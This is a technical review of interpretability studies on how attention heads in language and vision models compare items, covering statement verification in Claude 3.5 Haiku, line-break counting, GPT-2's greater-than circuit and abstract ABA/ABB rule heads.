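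In another test, directly amplifying the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer, and combining several heads had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads.

Kamath's group suggest that each concordance head might check a different aspect of the statement. The model would say "Yes" only if all the checks succeed, while one discordance head could be enough for a "No". They compare this to how a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without multiplying, because 1023331 is far too large and is odd.

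The asymmetry could have a simpler cause. If a head's output shifts the logit difference in proportion to its strength, then

$$\text{strength needed} = \frac{\text{original lead of the other answer}}{\text{shift per unit of strength}}$$

Suppose "No" leads by 6 in the prompt with "red", and "Yes" leads by 3 in the prompt with "yellow". If each unit of strength shifts the difference by 1, changing "No" to "Yes" takes twice as much strength as changing "Yes" to "No", even though no head is checking a separate aspect. Discordance heads might also write longer vectors.

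Amplifying several concordance heads together could help distinguish these explanations. If the model needs all the checks to succeed, the combined effect should exceed the sum of the separate effects. Combinations do work better than single heads, but this fits both explanations, since separate effects would also add up.

### "18+5=23"

The same heads also respond to sums. Haiku answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when a 6 replaced the 5. The concordance heads attended more from the "23" to the second operand when it was 5, and the discordance heads did so when it was 6.

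QK attribution again showed interactions between features for "numbers separated by an interval of 5" on the query side, at "23", and features for the operand, "5" or "6", on the key side. Pairing the interval features with "5" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing them with "6" had the opposite effects.

The query-side features can be the same in both prompts because 18 and 23 are 5 apart whichever operand is written between them. The change is therefore on the key side, whereas in the banana prompts it is on the query side. A head that responded only to certain colors or numbers in the query could not produce both results, so together they support the idea that these heads respond to the relation between query and key.

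Kamath and colleagues conclude that the model probably uses its ability to recognize sequences with steps of 5, such as 13, 18, 23. The sequence implies that the second operand should be 5, and the concordance heads detect whether it is. The evidence for sums consists only of attention patterns and attributions, with no intervention like the one on the colors.

It is also unclear how far this method extends. Text contains many sequences with steps of 5, so learning a feature for them would help a model. Learning one for steps of 277, which the model would need to check "348+277=625" in the same way, would help much less. For larger sums, the model might check the last digits and the approximate size separately, as in the 24 × 4 example. It might then accept some wrong results that pass both checks.

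### Checking a property or matching an answer

The main alternative is that the model computes the answer and compares it with the one in the prompt. Kamath's group found no clear evidence of this for either the banana or the sum. But their method can miss parts of a computation because the autoencoders do not reconstruct the activations perfectly. In their multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for example, reconstruction errors hid the inputs that would have shown how the model recognized the correct answer.

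The two accounts also overlap. To recognize that 18 and 23 are 5 apart, the model needs the same information that subtracting 18 from 23 would give. It then matches this 5 with the 5 in the prompt, so it does seem to derive a number and compare it, but that number is the missing operand rather than the sum. Similarly, if earlier layers add "yellow" to the "banana" token, the model has retrieved the right color before the head makes its comparison.

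The accounts differ on whether the model works out the answer to the question it was asked. One could test this in the banana example with "The taste of a banana is yellow?", since yellow is a property of bananas but not a taste. A head that only checks whether the property fits the noun should still attend from "yellow" to "banana". If the model instead compares "yellow" with an answer it has computed, the two should not match. Even if the heads only check fit, the model might answer "No" because other components detect the problem, so the heads' attention would be more informative than the answer.

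For the sum, researchers could make two separate changes to "18+5=23?":

- Replace the interval features at "23" with features for an interval of 6. If the model checks the operand, it should now answer "No".
- Replace the activations at the equals sign with those from "18+6=". If the model computes the sum there and compares it with "23", this should produce a "No", but it should have little effect on a check that reads the operand directly.

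No one seems to have published either test.

Sun and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, a computed sum is available for comparison only in the upper layers. Some of their error detectors combined two probes, one for the digit the model was about to write and one for the correct digit, and reported an error whenever the two disagreed. The success of these detectors doesn't show that the model compares the digits, because the researchers built that comparison into the detectors.

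Timing may explain why a model would check a property instead. If Haiku checks solutions before the sum is fully available, as the small models studied by Bertolazzi and colleagues do, an interval feature could still be ready in time for the check. Kamath's group think the two studies agree that models compute and validate by different mechanisms, but the heads are quite different. Consistency heads compare two written results, so they miss an error that occurs in both, while concordance heads relate the result to an operand and could detect that error.

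It is easiest to show that a model compares an item with a known answer when the answer is in the prompt. Lee and colleagues call this kind of comparison context-based verification. An example is their number puzzle, in which the model compares each written result with a target in the prompt. They call verification that relies on general knowledge prior-based. The banana question is of this kind because the prompt doesn't give the right color anywhere else.

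The later steps may still be similar. Lee's group found vectors in the MLPs of their puzzle model that promote words such as "success" or "correct". When they switched off the three heads needed for the check, the activations of most of these vectors fell to around zero or below. As in Haiku, attention heads make the comparison and later components represent the result. Lee and colleagues speculated that prior-based verification uses similar directions in the activations, but they did not test this.

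### A head that attends to the odd one out

The discordance heads attend to "banana" when the color does not fit. Luger and colleagues found a head in the middle layers of Haiku that also favors items that do not belong together, mostly places. They call this same-set suppression.

The first clue came from a text about basketball, in which the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a player for the Nets. In sentences the researchers then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

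A systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and stated that all of them were in a certain country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random ranking would put the foreign city first 20% of the time. The 98% figure describes only the ranking, so the foreign city need not get most of the head's attention.

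To see how this works, the researchers computed the head's query vector for each country from the text "The country X" and its key vector for each city from "The city X is well known". They subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key, then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting query and key vectors.

| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
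|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country's representation is slightly similar to those of its own cities. The head's query and key matrices reverse the sign, so the country's query points away from those cities' keys. Foreign cities are close to neutral. On average, the head finds the odd one out by lowering the scores of the country's own cities.

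The softmax makes the attention each city receives depend on the other cities' scores. Suppose the four cities that match the country score −2 each and the foreign one scores 0. If we ignore all other tokens, the foreign city gets about 0.65 of the attention and the others about 0.09 each. If all five cities belonged to the country, they would all score −2 and get 0.20 each. The head would then attend to cities that match the country because no other city scores higher.

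Subtracting the averages also affects what the similarities can explain. If $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the average query and key, and $q_c$ and $k_t$ are what is specific to country $c$ and city $t$, the score is

$$(\bar q + q_c)\cdot(\bar k + k_t) = \bar q\cdot\bar k + q_c\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k_t + q_c\cdot k_t$$

Within one sentence, the first two terms are the same for every city. The third measures how much countries in general attend to that city, and only the fourth, which the cosine similarities describe, depends on whether the city and the country belong together. A head can therefore attend strongly to places in general but less to places that belong together, much as head 1.5 of GPT-2 Small links words of the same category but attends less to identical ones.

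### Ivory Coast and Zambia

In ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. In one passage, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on a word that has nothing to do with places, the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

In QK attribution, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The passage described a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features at "a". The same-set suppression head then read those features. Because of this K-composition, looking at the tokens alone isn't enough to tell what the head is comparing.

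The researchers tested the explanation by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Same-set suppression would explain the low values for Zambia and Lusaka. But the median for other countries is also far below 0.87, even though they match Zambia no better than Ivory Coast does. Suppression can explain why Zambia is lower than most countries, but something else must make Ivory Coast so high. The positive contribution from the Ivory Coast and Zambian features is also larger than expected from the city experiment, where countries and foreign cities were neutral on average. Some mismatched pairs may contribute positively even if most do not.

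The direction of attention also changed. In the lists of cities, a country attended to the place that did not fit, but here that place did the attending. This did not surprise Luger's group, because they consider the lists a narrow case of a broader behavior.

Luger and colleagues describe same-set suppression as only part of what the head does with places. Some of the texts in which the head was most active were not about places. In others, it attended between places in the same region even though none was the odd one out. Competition in the softmax might explain some of these cases, as in the example with five matching cities, but they studied one pair of tokens at a time, which they note cannot reveal behavior that depends on competition between keys.

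The link between the same-set suppression head and the discordance heads is also unknown. Both respond to mismatches in the same model, but only the discordance heads have a known effect on the model's answers. Published experiments have examined where the suppression head attends but not what it outputs. Amplifying or removing its output while the model judges a statement such as "Lyon is a city in Spain" would test whether it affects the answer.

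## Heads that compare two quantities

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such text, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit. It receives only tokens, so it must work out how many characters the current line has and compare that count with the length of earlier lines. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make this comparison. The heads match a character count with a line length that differs from it by a certain amount.

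The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones between words, at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. Their main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters that stops after "also called", when the line has 42 characters. The continuation " aluminum." would add ten, which is too many for the line, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the next word is "tin", which fits, Haiku predicts "tin" instead.

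### Counts on a curve

Gurnee's group found ten features in Haiku that each respond to a different range of character counts since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't imply that Haiku stores the count as a single number that grows along one direction, because a linear probe can also recover the count from a weighted sum of such features.

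When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. They call this curve a one-dimensional manifold because the count alone determines the position on it. The representation is somewhat imprecise, as probes that chose among the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters.

Several heads in the first two layers together compute the character count. One attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Other heads make this switch at different points, so together their attention gives a rough count of tokens. Their outputs also correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five first-layer heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers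 reach 0.97.

### Matching at an offset

Haiku stores each line's length on a second curve, at the line break that ends the line. A head that the researchers call a boundary head compares the current count, in its query, with the stored length, in its key.

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed this through QK attribution, which showed a query feature for "35–50 characters so far" interacting with a key feature for "previous line 40–60 characters long". They then trained probes for every count and every line width, and multiplied the probe directions by the head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$. In the residual stream, the direction for a count was most similar to the direction for the same width, but they report a maximum cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After multiplication by the boundary head's matrices, the maximum was close to 1, and it occurred where the count was slightly below the width. A random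 head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

A circle shows how this works. Suppose each character takes up 2 degrees, so that a count of $i$ is at $2i$ degrees and a width of $k$ is at $2k$ degrees. If $W_{QK}$ rotates the query forward by 20 degrees, or 10 characters, the score is

$$s = 100\cos\big(2^\circ\,(i + 10 - k)\big)$$

where 100 is an invented scale. With a width of 50, the key is at 100 degrees. A count of 40 is at 80 degrees, and the rotation moves it to 100, so the score has its maximum of 100. The score is 76.6 at a count of 20 and 94.0 at a count of 50. With a width of 90, the maximum comes at a count of 80. One rotation therefore detects "10 characters left" at any width.

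This would not work if the model stored each count as a single number. The score would then have the form $(ai+b)(ck+d)$, which rises or falls steadily as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end.

### Why one head is not enough

Suppose each head can attend only to the line break or to a default token with a fixed score of 97. The scores then determine how much attention the line break gets. The table shows this attention for head A, which is the head in the example, and for head B, which rotates its query by 15 characters instead of 10.

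| Characters left | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Head A gives the same result for 5 and 15 characters because its attention decreases on both sides of its peak. Head B gives clearly different results for these two cases. Head A's attention also changes very little near its peak, while head B's changes faster there.

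Haiku has several sets of about three boundary heads, and the heads in each set have a range of offsets. In the set that Gurnee's group studied most closely, one head alone would produce similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters were left. Each head's output varies along almost a single direction, as expected if the head mostly adds the same vector in different amounts. The sum of the three outputs follows a curve in two dimensions, with the distances evenly spaced along it.

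Haiku must then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word, and unlike the first comparison, this one doesn't depend on a match between a query and a key. Late in the model, the two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random position before a break above a random other position 91% of the time.

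### Interventions and "visual illusions"

To check that Haiku uses the count, Gurnee's group set its main directions to zero in one early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, they also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

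Making this change in six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to alter whether Haiku predicted a line break. The same two kinds of experiment also worked on the two-dimensional representation of the number of characters left.

These tests cover the comparison's inputs and outputs well, but the evidence for the matching rule itself comes from the heads' weights and attention patterns. A more direct test of the rule would change the count only where the boundary heads compute their queries, as Kamath and colleagues did with the color of the banana.

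The researchers also looked for text that would disrupt the counting. Some of the heads that measure line length normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing line lengths, drew some attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one.

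They then tried 180 pairs of characters. The probability of a line break was originally 0.79. Most pairs changed it only moderately, and the break remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "}}", had a large effect. Pairs that distracted the heads more also tended to affect the prediction more. This correlation supports the account of how Haiku measures lines, although code symbols might also affect the prediction by making the text look like code. The correlation does not separately test the boundary heads.

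### The greater-than task in GPT-2 Small

Other comparisons of numbers don't use matching heads. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small gave valid end years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

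For path patching, Hanna's group replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01". A component that normally favours years above 32 should then favour years above 1, including wrong answers such as 15. When they patched each component's direct path to the logits, the largest effects came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1, the successor head from the sequence tasks. An MLP cannot read earlier positions, so they next patched the paths into these MLPs. MLP 9 relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

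From the end of the sentence, the circuit's heads attend to the last two digits of the start year. Converting the heads' outputs into logits shows that they raise the start year itself the most. The heads therefore carry "32" to the final position without comparing it with anything. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above 32, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 of these years. MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct path lowered performance by 14%, while patching its indirect paths lowered it by 39%.

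No single neuron in MLP 10 can compute "greater than", because each one promotes and suppresses a fixed set of years, and only the strength of this effect varies. The ten most important neurons together roughly compute it.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers gave the real start year only to the circuit's paths and "01" to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, it was −36.6 points.

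The prompt contains only one of the two years, so there is no second number for a head to match. GPT-2 also applies this circuit when a sentence gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, so it wrongly predicts later years. The circuit seems to raise the probability of any number above the one it receives, whether or not a larger number fits the sentence.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the start years lie in order along a curve in the heads' outputs. But removing the curve's main directions had little effect, and removing all the year information a linear method could extract from the outputs lowered the probability difference only to 64.7 points. An orderly curve is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it to compute.

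### Two numbers in the prompt

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the MLPs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compare the two numbers in a prompt such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". An attention head could make this comparison, since the prompt contains both numbers, but head 14.14 attends from the second number to the first whatever their values, and copies the first number's size.

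The residual stream at the second number then contains the sizes of both numbers, along nearly perpendicular directions. Some neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a general comparison. Patching the two directions had much less effect when the researchers kept twelve of these neurons at their original values.

When the researchers copied activations from the prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered "3" instead of "60". The patch had transferred the result of the comparison, that the first number was larger, rather than the number 60.

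In this model, too, the numbers lie on a curve, but changing a single direction for each number was enough to control the answer. Hindupur and colleagues think this challenges the idea that a detailed map of such curves reveals how a model computes. They acknowledge that their patches show which directions are sufficient, and that the model may have other ways to compute the answer.

This result is compatible with the one for Haiku because the tasks differ. To find the larger number, a model only has to determine whether a difference is above or below zero, and a straight boundary is enough for that. A boundary head has to respond most strongly to one particular difference, which requires a curve. To determine whether the next word fits, Haiku also needs only a threshold, and it too uses perpendicular directions.

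### Line breaking in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) tested several model families on text wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks. Most newer models did much better, and their average activations for each count usually formed a smooth curve.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² for the count | Layer |
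|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |

The layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku. The two Pythia models had similar probe scores, but the larger one predicted nearly twice as many line breaks, so a model can represent the count without using it well. Because every line had the same width, the experiment could not test whether the models compare the count with the width.

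A small transformer doesn't need to compare its position in the line with the line width if all its training text has the same width. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained such a model and found that the counting curve appeared at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the curve's directions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed.

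In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the count's three main directions at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Errors increased sharply, whereas removing three random directions had little effect. After the researchers trained the model to move its layer-5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct output, its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters.

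Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6 characters, but hardly improved the helix. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance before this training and 73% after, compared with 93% after training on the helix itself. Copying only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9 characters. So Llama uses the helix, but most of the improvement came from other changes.

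Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) describe the closest match to the boundary heads in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given number of words that end in a given word. Patching showed that layer 18 is the last layer where the model reads the target length from the prompt. In that layer, only heads 18.24, 18.28 and 18.30 moved a noticeable amount of information from the target length to the sentence. Head 18.28 was most active early in the sentence, 18.24 became active around the middle, and 18.30 peaked just before the end.

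The model can also infer a length from examples. Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts with two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

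In the three heads, queries for the current position and keys for the stored length lie on similar curves and match best when the position equals the length. All three heads share the same keys, so the differences in where they attend must come from their queries. These results are good evidence that the mechanism is not specific to Haiku, although two of the three authors also worked on the original study.

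Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for other quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, with mixed results. The averages for bracket depth and table column varied mostly along one dimension. Indentation usually needed two or three dimensions, and the size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order. But in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, bracket depths 2 to 10 had almost identical directions and only depth 0 was clearly different, which is closer to a detector for "outside all brackets" than to a count.

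They also measured how much each head "twists" the averages, by comparing the distances between them before and after multiplication by $W_Q$:

$$\text{twist} = 1 - \text{corr}(d_{\text{before}},\ d_{\text{after}})$$

The highest indentation score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's score is only 2.4 to 3.8 times as high, although Bassi and Tomar describe its twisting as 4 to 10 times stronger. In Qwen, the heads that twisted indentation most kept the levels in order, but those that twisted number size did not.

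This score is a poor test for boundary heads. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged and so has zero twist, but a rotation is what lets a head match a count with a slightly larger width. The score also leaves out the keys, so even a high value doesn't show that a head compares two quantities.

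## Heads that represent sameness apart from the items themselves

In "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the third token repeats the first, though the two examples share no tokens. Researchers write this rule as ABA. A language model that has read both examples should continue "ks ixe" with "ks". Under the rule ABB, as in "ilege iac iac", the third token repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". Ordinary induction heads are little help because neither "ks" nor "ixe" appeared in the earlier examples. The model has to represent which positions hold the same token, whatever that token is.

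Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 5,120 attention heads. They filled the patterns with random tokens, so the model could not get the answer from associations learned in training. With two examples, the model reached 95% accuracy.

### Three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve the task in turn.

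| Kind of head | Layers | Acts at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third token of each example | The earlier copy of that token | Its role, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt | Third tokens of the examples | The role of the next token |
| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt | The token with that role in "ks ixe" | That token |

The matching of tokens happens in the first stage. A symbol abstraction head compares tokens through its queries and keys, so the second "iac" attends to the first. But its value vectors mainly contain a token's place within the example. If $p_1$ stands for "first place" and $p_2$ for "second place", the head writes roughly

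$$A_{31}\,p_1 + A_{32}\,p_2$$

where $A_{31}$ and $A_{32}$ are the attention weights from the third token to the first and second. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is the same for "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest". The tokens determine the weights but do not appear in the output. The duplicate token heads of GPT-2 Small also seem to pass on a location, though not one relative to an example.

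The heads' average attention patterns largely agreed with this account, and they were clearer in the second example than in the first.

### The same token in two roles

To separate a token's role from its identity, the researchers built pairs of prompts like this one:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
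| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Both prompts have the same third tokens and the same answer, but the tokens' roles differ. The researchers copied a head's output at the third tokens from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. Nothing should change if the head writes only the token's identity, but if it writes the role, the model should now apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". Neither prompt has that answer, so the patch cannot simply have carried it over.

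The mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the expected new answer. With $f$ for the logits before the patch and $f^*$ for those after it,

$$s = [f^*(\text{ixe}) - f^*(\text{ks})] - [f(\text{ixe}) - f(\text{ks})]$$

If the patch cuts the lead of "ks" from 2 to 1, the score is 1. For symbolic induction heads, the researchers used the same pairs but patched the end of the prompt. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped only the last two tokens, which changed the answer's identity but not its role. The three tests identified largely separate heads, in the expected order of layers.

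A symbol abstraction head could get a high score without matching tokens itself. Suppose a head always copies the first token of an example to the third position, where an MLP compares the two. In the ABB prompt, the head copies "ilege". Patching that into the ABA prompt would make the MLP detect a mismatch and represent the pattern as ABB, so the head would score well. The attention patterns are evidence against this explanation, because the heads attend to the second token in ABB prompts.

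### What the heads' vectors contain

The content of the heads' outputs is also evidence against it. In a representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how similar a component's vectors are across many prompts, then correlate these similarities with a prediction. Yang's group tested two predictions: that vectors are similar when the role is the same, and that they are similar when the token is the same.

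| Kind of head | Vector | Correlation with role | Correlation with token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Query | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| | Key | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| | Value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | Output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Value | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| | Output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Query | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| | Key | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| | Value | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| | Output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

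If a head copied tokens, its output should resemble the token more than the role, as the retrieval heads' output does. The symbol abstraction heads' output resembles the role more. However, their queries already correlate with the role, even though each query is computed from the third token before the head has moved any information there. Some of these heads probably build on a match that an earlier head made.

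The outputs also keep some information about the tokens. To check whether any part of the outputs doesn't depend on the tokens, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish the two rules, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was 98.6% accurate on the symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% on the symbolic induction heads. The outputs also resembled the roles less closely on prompts that the model got wrong, with the correlation for symbolic induction heads falling from 0.63 to 0.49.

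Symbolic induction heads seem to find the corresponding position in earlier examples and retrieve the role stored there. Their name suggests instead that they match the preceding role, as an ordinary induction head matches the preceding token. Both mechanisms lead to the same prediction for ABA and ABB, so Yang and colleagues added four-token rules such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with position (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29).

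Consistent with this, they also found that a head's symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with its prefix-matching score, but 0.86 with its score as a function vector head (one that carries information about a task).

In the ablation test, the researchers removed heads in order of their mediation scores, starting with the highest. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect. They concluded that the three kinds are necessary and sufficient. The evidence that they are necessary is good, but "sufficient" is too strong, because each patch changed some heads while the rest of the model kept running.

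### Fewer examples and smaller models

The researchers repeated the mediation tests on 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly, with very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. But GPT-2 Small can detect repeated names, so it may have trouble using the match. The mediation score would miss a head that writes the role if no later layer used that role.

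Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in Gemma 2 2B as the number of examples grew. With one example, the model completed only 17% of ABA prompts correctly, but the heads were already detectable. The score of the main symbolic induction head for ABB rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. The important heads stayed mostly the same as the number of examples increased.

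Wessel then tested prompts with no examples, only the two tokens to complete. Copying in the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from a ten-example ABA prompt raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%. When the outputs came from an ABB prompt, the model tended to repeat the second token instead. Copying in the outputs of random heads had almost no effect.

Retrieval heads carry the answer token itself, which may account for part of the gain. A cleaner test patched only symbolic induction heads, from prompts with completely different tokens into prompts with one example. In Llama 3.1 8B, ABA accuracy rose to 83%, the same as when the tokens were shared. Different tokens gave 69% of the improvement from shared tokens in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3 4B. The rule's representation therefore seems independent of the tokens in Llama but only partly independent in the two smaller models.

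### Training models to represent the roles

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules to find out when such representations develop. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two tokens of a second, which the model had to finish. In a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the model did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, it kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position, and later layers appeared to rotate these so that the right one reached the output.

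Li and Webb averaged the activations at the example's third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, which gave the role vectors $e_A$ and $e_B$. In a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation $z$ at that token in every layer:

$$z \leftarrow z - e_A + e_B$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the other rule's answer. It rose with the diversity of the training data.

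| What varied | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | Close to 100% from 500 tokens |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Tokens with a fixed role | Near 0% if all have one | 98% if none has one |

The first row is weak evidence about how models represent sameness, because models trained on few prompts memorised them and failed on new ones. A low flip rate is expected from a model that has not learned the rule.

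The last row is more informative. If every token appears only as A or only as B in training, the model can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with anything. Models trained this way were nearly always right on ordinary test prompts. Those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, which suggests that they had learned the roles of particular tokens.

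Longer training can also change how a model solves the task. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% when the 12-layer transformer first became accurate and rose sharply much later. A model with two layers and two heads per layer learned more slowly, but its flip rate was already 96% when it became accurate.

### Sameness without attention

Li and Webb then changed the architecture. Transformers that used one matrix for queries, keys and values still had a flip rate of 100%. The rate was about 90% when a small neural network replaced the dot product of query and key. A plain MLP without attention reached 100% in all five runs. Li and Webb concluded that these representations develop because of data diversity and don't require a special architecture.

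The version without dot products still had attention and computed a score for every pair of positions, so it could compare tokens without the bilinear form. The plain MLP received all the tokens as one long vector, which lets a single neuron combine the first token with the third. Because the MLP has no separate stream for the third token, the researchers had to add the role vector to its entire hidden state. They do not know how the MLP detects that two tokens are the same.

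A role vector that works across tokens therefore shows that a model represents the rule, but it doesn't show that an attention head did the matching. Even in an ordinary transformer, an MLP could do the matching after a head brings information about the two tokens to the same position, as the MLPs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct do when comparing two numbers.

### "Same" and "different" in images

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained such models to judge whether two objects had the same shape and color. In a harder task, each image contained two pairs of objects, and the model had to judge whether the pairs showed the same relation. Two pairs of mismatched objects count as "same", because both show the relation "different". Versions of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely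 used image models, were right at least 97% of the time on both tasks.

The researchers measured how much of each head's attention stayed within an object. In the first half of the CLIP model, most heads attended from an object's patches to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked in layer 5 or 6. In the harder task, attention between the pairs peaked in a later layer. One would expect this order if the model first assembles each object from its patches and then compares the objects. However, the measure averages over "same" and "different" images, so it cannot show whether any head attends more strongly when two objects match.

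Lepori and colleagues found separate subspaces for shape and color in the early layers. Replacing one object's color vector with the other's could change the model's answer from "different" to "same". They also gave both objects the same artificial color vector. This worked well when the vector was the sum of two real color vectors, less well when it was a blend of two, and not at all when it was random. So the comparison extends beyond the colors in the training images, but not to arbitrary content.

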